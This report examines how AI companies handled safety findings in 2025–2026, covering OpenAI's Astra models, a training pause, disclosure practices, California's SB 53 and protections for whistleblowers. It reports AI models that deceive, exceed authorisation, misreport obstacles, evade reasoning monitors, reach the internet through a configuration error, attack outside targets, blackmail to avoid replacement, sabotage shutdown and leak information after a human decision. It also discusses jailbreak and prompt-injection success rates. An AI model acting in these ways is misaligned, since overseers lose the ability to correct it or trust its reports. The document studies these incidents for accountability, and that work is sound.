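OpenAI's management responded by slowing work on Astra. The company paused any internal use of the model that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all of its work as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

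The slowdown went beyond Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It had also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources towards safety.

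OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model had exploited two previously unknown flaws in a browser component. In another, it had turned newly discovered flaws into a way to take over a computer when its browser opened a file. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

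The threshold therefore gave OpenAI time to add safeguards but did not prevent the release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added filters and monitoring, and initially limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

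That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The other layers had to stop most of the attempts that got past the refusals. OpenAI judged that the layers together "sufficiently" minimised the risk, which was the loose standard set by the framework.

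OpenAI's statements are good evidence of what it tested and paused, but they don't show how long the safety work delayed the launch. Axios noted that OpenAI had given no public release date before August. The delay could have been a month, or only a few days if Astra was not otherwise ready.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI again stopped training its latest models on 25 September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found keys for obtaining data from the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

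OpenAI's pause in frontier AI training also had a more recent cause. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of the company's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

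Three days later the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that the launch had been planned for October in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. It attributes the concerns about the model's behaviour to researchers who tested it internally.

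Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said the model had improved on its predecessor in some areas but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

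Jain also said the standard is hard to set, because a model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, while one that always finds a way round may do things nobody authorised. Developers have to choose a point between the two, and the persistence that helps a model complete more tasks may make it both more valuable to customers and less safe. In this case OpenAI gave up the more autonomous product on the eve of its developer conference.

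David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who advocates a pause in AI development, welcomed OpenAI's decision but told Al Jazeera that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, objected that technology companies still decide for themselves what is safe. Her objection applies even if OpenAI made the right choice, because the same managers could have decided to launch.

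The public evidence consists mostly of Jain's statements and press reports. They establish that OpenAI cancelled the release and give its stated reason. Without the test results, an outsider cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell far below the standard or just missed it.

### From the pause to GPT-6.2 Astra

The September pause lasted less than a week. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. In the meantime, it had assigned teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and barred its most advanced models from the internet during training.

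KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company had also resumed internal use of these models. The pause covered training and internal use, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest commercial product, stayed on sale throughout.

Testing defences by attacking them is more convincing than declaring them adequate, but OpenAI designed the exercise and decided when it had passed. Some outside evidence suggested that its systems had needed the work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

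GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, within two months of the restart. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, as it does GPT-6 Astra, so the company could not rely on the model being too weak to do serious damage. For Astra-class models, OpenAI relies on filters against misuse, monitors that read a model's reasoning and can stop an unauthorised action, and training that makes the models respect restrictions. The ban on internet access was a safeguard for training and does not protect a customer who connects the finished model to the internet.

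In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This resembles one of Jain's complaints, about how GPT-6.1 Astra reported on its work. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the problem.

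According to the model's safety report, as quoted by Zvi, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on. The result does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the cancelled model may have been much worse on the same tests. Comparing all three models against one fixed pass mark would show whether it did.

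### The cases compared

| Case | Finding or concern | Who raised it | Management's answer | What followed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time to test for catastrophic risk | Safety staff | A week was enough; no corners cut | Launch on the planned date; OpenAI rethought its testing | Good on time pressure, weak on danger |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour felt "off" | Expert testers | Test scores and users' reactions were good | Launch, then withdrawal within days | Strong; OpenAI admits the error |
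| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Violent and sexualised images from ordinary prompts | An engineer outside the product team | Use internal channels; product stays available | Microsoft blocked some prompts after publicity | Strong on the images, weak on motive |
| Figure AI, 2025 | Robots able to cause severe injury | Head of product safety | Denies the allegations | Dismissal and a lawsuit; a new robot went ahead | One side's complaint, with checkable claims |
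| Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Internal testers and experts | Slowed development | Release 27 days later with more safeguards | Good on the tests, weak on the length of the delay |
| Training pause, September 2026 | Agents exceeded instructions; one model got online | OpenAI's reviews of its agents | Stopped training and internal use | Restart within a week under new controls | Good on the dates; OpenAI judged its own repairs |
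| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | Internal researchers | Cancelled the release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Good on the decision, little public test data |

### What separates the launches from the delays

A written threshold clearly influenced OpenAI's actions in August 2026. The company had promised in advance to treat Critical hacking ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, and it acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. In the four launches, no finding had crossed a published threshold.

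But a threshold can't explain the whole pattern. OpenAI had a framework when it launched GPT-4o in 2024, and employees complained that the company left too little time for the tests. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions, although neither is among the framework's main categories. The cancellation fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy episode to let bad behaviour block a launch, so the company may have learned from that mistake.

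The later evidence also included measurements, which a manager can dismiss but only by giving a reason. In April 2025 the testers had only an impression to set against favourable scores. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing directly whether models stayed within their instructions. In one such test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

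The recent accident is probably at least as important. All three decisions to hold back came within ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the earlier launch model, an accident raises the estimated probability of harm, and the attention that follows raises the company's own losses if harm occurs again. Both push towards delay, and because they arrived together in July, nobody can tell from these cases which had more effect.

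One earlier case suggests that a company may delay a release without an accident prompting it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could download. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) says that Altman wanted more safety tests and stressed that the company could not take the weights back. OpenAI released the model that August, after training a version of it to be harmful and finding that even this version stayed below the company's High threshold. Because the release was irreversible, a mistake would have been more serious than with a model on OpenAI's own servers. By contrast, the company withdrew the April 2025 update in about a day once it had decided to.

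The cost of delay seems to explain only some of these decisions. GPT-4o was a major new product launched against a rival's event, so postponing it would have been expensive. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably cheaper, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days and customers already had a strong model. The August slowdown is harder to explain this way. OpenAI said it was very costly, and a few days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

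The same article noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Going public could make delay more expensive, since investors want growth, but it could also make a second accident ruinous. A commercial motive can therefore lead to caution as well as haste, so OpenAI's decision to hold a model back does not prove that safety staff had gained more authority.

A more cynical explanation is that calling a model dangerous also advertises it as powerful. That might explain the August statement, which drew attention to Astra's abilities a month before customers could buy it, but it explains the other decisions poorly. OpenAI gained little prestige from saying that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, and it confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper had reported it.

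These comparisons are weak evidence. The same executives at one company made all three decisions to hold back, within two months and in response to the same accident, so the decisions are closer to one observation than to three. The four launches come from three companies and include an image generator and a robot. Any difference between the groups could be due to the products or to how much more capable models had become by 2026.

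### Findings that never become public

It is also hard to draw conclusions from known cases because most of them became known when someone leaked, sued, got hurt or issued a statement. If a tester finds a serious flaw and engineers fix it before launch, the company has little reason to announce it and reporters have little reason to cover it. The public also hears nothing when a manager buries a finding and no visible harm follows.

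This effect can make a company that fixes most of its serious findings appear to bury about as many as it fixes. Suppose a company has 200 serious findings, fixes 180 and buries 20. The public learns of 2% of the fixed findings, because the company rarely talks about them, and 20% of the buried ones, because its staff are willing to speak to reporters. That produces about 4 public cases of each kind (3.6 fixed and 4 buried).

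Company B fixes 20 serious findings and buries 180. It announces 20% of its fixes and keeps its staff quiet, so only 2% of the buried findings come out. The public again sees about 4 fixed findings and 4 buried ones. The two companies' public records look alike, although Company A buries 10% of its serious findings and Company B buries 90%.

The public ratio of buried to fixed findings is the true ratio multiplied by how many times as likely a buried finding is to become public. For Company A, the true ratio is 20 to 180, or 1 to 9, and a buried finding is ten times as likely to become public, so the public ratio is 10 to 9. Someone who knows only the public ratio can't work out the true one, and collecting more newspaper stories would not help, because they would be selected in the same way.

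Whether a fault becomes public also depends on the kind of harm it causes. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and anyone could recognise flattery, so the faulty update was exposed within days. If a model had given a few criminals useful help, they would have had good reason to keep quiet. Known cases will therefore over-represent faults that are easy to see.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown may have been the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of hacking concerns. Earlier ones may have gone unnoticed, since a company that has never announced a launch date can postpone the launch by six weeks for safety reasons without outsiders knowing. METR and Redwood's pilot review offers a rare look at findings that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The public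 learned of the weaknesses they found because outsiders did the testing and published the results months later. OpenAI says it patched those weaknesses.

The same uncertainty applies to comparisons between companies. OpenAI accounts for five of the seven cases in the table. It may handle findings worse than its rivals, but it also has one of the most widely used products, attracts heavy press coverage, and has published unusually detailed accounts of its failures. A company may be absent from the table because its safety team is excellent or because its employees are afraid to talk.

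## What companies tell the public about their findings

Apart from leaks and lawsuits, the public learns of findings mostly through safety reports. The company that built a model writes its safety report and chooses most of the tests in it, so the company has many chances to soften a finding without saying anything false.

### From finding to paragraph

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on how the company complies with California and European law, staff record the results of their risk assessments in a formal model report. They also write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong later, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI then publishes "details of these assessments" in a safety report or elsewhere when the model launches.

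The framework does not name the people who draft and edit the public text, and other companies rarely name theirs. Typically, the team that ran a test drafts the passage about it, and an editor combines the passages. At OpenAI, David Robinson led this work until he resigned. Legal, security and communications staff then comment on the draft. Reviewers and editors may each have a sensible reason to cut or soften something. A security reviewer might remove the prompts because readers could copy them, a lawyer might change "dangerous" to "elevated risk", and an editor might drop the number of attempts to save space.

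*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses why developers withhold information about models they use themselves. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them, and details of how staff use a model could help competitors. A company may also fear criticism if it admits that a model works with little human oversight. The paper recommends that developers publish summaries and share the sensitive details in confidence with regulators and trusted outsiders.

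Fear of criticism is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the other two, because people may need to know about a practice that would alarm them. But a reader who sees only a gap in the text cannot tell which of the three reasons led to it.

### Two truthful sentences

In the invented example, a red team got a model to complete a harmful task in 6 of 200 attempts. Suppose the company has since added a filter but has not tested it. Its safety report could truthfully include either of these sentences:

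- "The model did not complete the harmful task in 97% of attempts, and we have since added a further safeguard."
- "The model completed the harmful task in 6 of 200 attempts, which could mean 300 successes a day, and we have not tested our new filter."

The first sentence sounds reassuring because it leaves out the sample size, the expected number of attempts and the lack of a test. The second sounds alarming partly because it leaves out the assumption that people will make 10,000 similar attempts a day.

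Averaging across tasks can make the risk look much smaller still. Suppose the team tried 50 harmful tasks 200 times each, and the only successes were six attempts at this one. The average success rate is then 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%. That figure is correct, but someone who wants help with this task still has a 3% chance of getting it on each attempt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much it can matter how attacks are counted. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, counted one at a time. In a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, but counting explains part of the gap. At Astra's 0.21% failure rate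 in OpenAI's test, 15 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once.

A model's test results, and its apparent improvement over the previous model, can depend on whether it is tested with safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces, where it could cause harm by, for example, making an unauthorised payment. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. OpenAI published both comparisons, but a company that wanted to advertise its progress could quote only the first, which shows a more than fivefold improvement, even though customers would see a smaller one.

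Omitting the sample size matters most when a company reports no failures. "We observed no failures" could describe 20 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, or 2,000 attempts, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15%.

Comparisons with an older model can also hide the absolute numbers. In its public summary, OpenAI wrote that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of the company's own coding work. The full report gives the counts, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

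### What outside evaluators found in Astra

The same safety report includes results from outside evaluators, which readers can compare with OpenAI's own results, such as those from the hacking test in which Astra never attacked anything outside its task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

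These results are consistent with OpenAI's, because the company had planted two services for Astra to attack, while the institute simulated a much wider range of targets. The 12% figure also needs caution, because Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation and may have behaved worse as a result. The institute was still studying this effect. It noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

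Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, obtained a more favourable result. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days to evaluate Astra, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

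OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results with their sample sizes. In its separate seven-point overview for general readers, however, OpenAI says that Astra is stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and mentions neither evaluator. OpenAI does disclose some bad news there, including that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but a customer who read only the overview would not learn about the 60 runs.

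OpenAI also changed the full report. Six days after the launch, it added a warning that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart to reduce confusion. The company dated these changes, so later readers can trace them, but launch-day readers did not see the warning.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's experience in May 2025 shows why a company might prefer to publish less. It released a 120-page safety report with its new model, Claude Opus 4. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the report and the reaction to it.

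In one test, Anthropic's staff placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it often tried blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had built the scenario to force a choice between accepting replacement and using manipulation, so the result does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

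News outlets reported in headlines that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Social media users also criticized Anthropic for another test, in which the model alerted the authorities to supposedly unethical use. Some critics said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought the backlash would probably lead other developers to disclose less.

A company that doesn't test its models for misbehavior has no findings to report. Suppose two companies have models that misbehave in the same way an average of once in every 500 runs. The first company does 1,000 runs and has about an 86% chance of seeing the problem. The second does 50 runs and has about a 10% chance. If the second company finds nothing, it can truthfully publish a cleaner report even though its model is just as dangerous. When readers think less of a company for each problem it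 reports, they reward it for testing less.

Outsiders can weaken this incentive by running their own tests. In the same month, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even after being explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. OpenAI had just launched a website to publish more of its safety results, and Palisade's announcement drew attention to a result that OpenAI had not produced.

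### Does candour earn trust?

Anthropic expected openness to help it in the long run. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on its AI platform, told Goldman before the launch that the company wanted to pressure all developers to improve safely, which he called a "race to the top".

Charnock and colleagues argue that openness also builds trust. When a company describes its practices, others can check its later claims against that record, so governments and the public have more reason to believe the company.

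The evidence that openness improves safety is fairly good. The paper cites a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways round filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. In these cases, however, the companies opened their systems to a few experts, which risks their reputation much less than a public report.

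There is less evidence that candour wins customers or the goodwill of regulators. Charnock and colleagues argue that it does but do not measure the effect. The backlash against Anthropic is a counterexample in the short term, though angry comments on social media may be a poor guide to what business customers decided to buy.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Other companies had already released models with late safety reports or none. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a "frontier" model and did not need its own report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card only weeks later. It had called the first version experimental and said it would publish the card once the model became generally available. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Goldman.

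Both explanations have some merit. If a model is no more capable than one the company has already tested, a full new report may add little, and a limited trial can reveal problems before a wider launch. But the companies themselves decided what counted as "frontier" or "experimental". Google's users also had access to the model for weeks before they could read about its risks.

Even a report published on time can omit tests of some versions of a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 report relied partly on assumption for the Pro version. That version was the same model using more computing power to answer, so the company treated the standard version's safety results as a good guide and did not repeat the tests. This approach may be reasonable for many harms, but extra computing power can help a model complete a dangerous task that it would otherwise fail.

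### What California requires

California has since limited this discretion. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company's own label no longer determines whether a model counts as frontier.

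The strictest duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A safety report containing this information meets the requirement.

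The law forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law.

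These duties might not cover the softer sentence about the 6 successes. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that certain kinds of model behaviour will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many harmful tasks fall below that threshold. The law also requires summaries but does not specify sample sizes, worst cases or results without safeguards.

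Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They may not redact material just because it is embarrassing, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had used a trade secret as an excuse to do so.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the earlier launch model, where a delay costs $50 million, a $1 million penalty would rarely change the decision. A lawsuit's effect on the company's reputation could matter more.

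### Disputes over OpenAI's reports in 2026

By late 2026, the main dispute about OpenAI's safety reports was over their contents, since the company published Astra's report on launch day. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The group had made a similar accusation in February about the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

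The newer complaint concerns the governance framework that OpenAI published in May. The framework sets risk tiers from one to three for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but defines no tiers for it. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Astra gave no tiers and instead used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied.

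The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. The company promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But SB 53 requires a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework, and OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

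One requirement for the second tier is that a model can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when told to. Readers have some of the evidence, but without Astra's tier they do not know whether OpenAI judged it serious enough for the second tier.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and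 the complaint's heading does not cite SB 53.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, and Bonta might have sued over the breach even if OpenAI had handed over everything. But his complaint about the company's secrecy gives some support to the argument that candour helps with regulators.

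## What happens to employees who press a safety concern

A tester who thinks a company has understated a finding can raise it again internally, report it to a government body, go public or resign. How much each choice could harm the tester depends partly on the company's policies and on contracts the tester may have signed years earlier.

### Raising a concern inside the company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

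OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the course of ordinary work, because judging them often takes technical context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing so, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a service introduced in April 2024 that accepts anonymous reports (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it can exchange messages with anonymous reporters but has no access to metadata that would identify them. A report's contents could still narrow down who sent it, for example if it quotes transcripts that only four testers have seen.

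OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct such as fraud or harassment.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a company policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
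| Timing | Acknowledgement within about two working days, and normally an update within 30 days | No deadline in the policy |
| Possible result | Discipline or a change of policy | No further action, or escalation to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |

Suppose a tester complains that a manager wrongly lowered the rating of the hypothetical finding with 6 successes in 200 attempts to "medium". Compliance would check whether the manager had the authority and evidence to decide, but not necessarily whether the rating was correct. This is a reasonable job for a team that can't redo a technical assessment, and it could help when a warning has not reached the people in charge. It would have helped less in the case of the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face breach, because the executives had received the warning and answered it.

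Anthropic has simulated what one of its models might do after an executive hears a safety concern and decides to go ahead. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (July 2026), researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic that was preparing to launch a model with conflicting safety results. Claude emailed a fictional version of the chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Claude told him it respected the decision, then tried to alert outside researchers and helped a junior employee leak the information. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as dangerous. The researchers had told Claude to "do the right thing, even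 when it's hard", so the result is a poor guide to how often it would leak information in a real office. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, was still worried that the model had overridden a human decision, even if its reasons were ethical.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels for employees: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes the first reporting policy Anthropic published as partial, covering only such violations. A tester who thinks a manager followed the rules but misjudged the danger may therefore have to use the general forum, which Anthropic does not describe as anonymous.

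AIWI has doubts about OpenAI's policy, including whether the people who handle reports are separate enough from the legal department, human resources and executives. It warns that a company's internal policy usually gives employees no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says it does. Employees may still have legal protection regardless of the policy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* suggests that OpenAI had used such terms since 2017.

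Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, and he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so giving up the money would not have left him free to discuss everything he knew.

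Kelsey Piper of the news website Vox described OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May. Altman apologised and said he had not known that they allowed the company to take back equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

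A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. AIWI cites an estimate from a post on the forum LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, while only five have publicly confirmed their release. The true number released may be much higher, since most people have no reason to announce it. But before May 2024, outsiders could learn little from the lack of public criticism by former employees, because many who had criticisms may have signed away the right to voice them.

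Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. Some of them may protect their staff in ways they haven't disclosed, but their employees have no public promise to rely on when deciding whether to speak.

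### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks, support open criticism, and not punish employees who share confidential information about risks.

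OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI has since largely met the first request, and the Integrity Line partly meets the second. The company has not accepted the last request. It still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as well as its own interests.

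Outsiders often can't judge a warning without technical details, but those details might help a competitor or a hostile government copy the model. Regulators could receive them in confidence, which is one reason employees' right to contact regulators matters.

A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024 alleged that OpenAI's agreements had interfered with employees' right to raise concerns with federal regulators. Luskin (2024), announcing the complaint for the whistleblowers' law firm, wrote that the agreements illegally blocked such reports. This restriction would have been more serious than a ban on public criticism because it would also have prevented employees from reporting concerns confidentially. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint.

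Five senators then asked Altman how OpenAI would meet its public safety commitments and whether it had removed provisions that penalised employees for raising concerns. A few days later Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own letter, in which he also asked how many employees had requested the company's permission to give information to federal authorities (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, although OpenAI said the policy had long been in place internally.

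### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied on 8 October with an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The next day OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or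 speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

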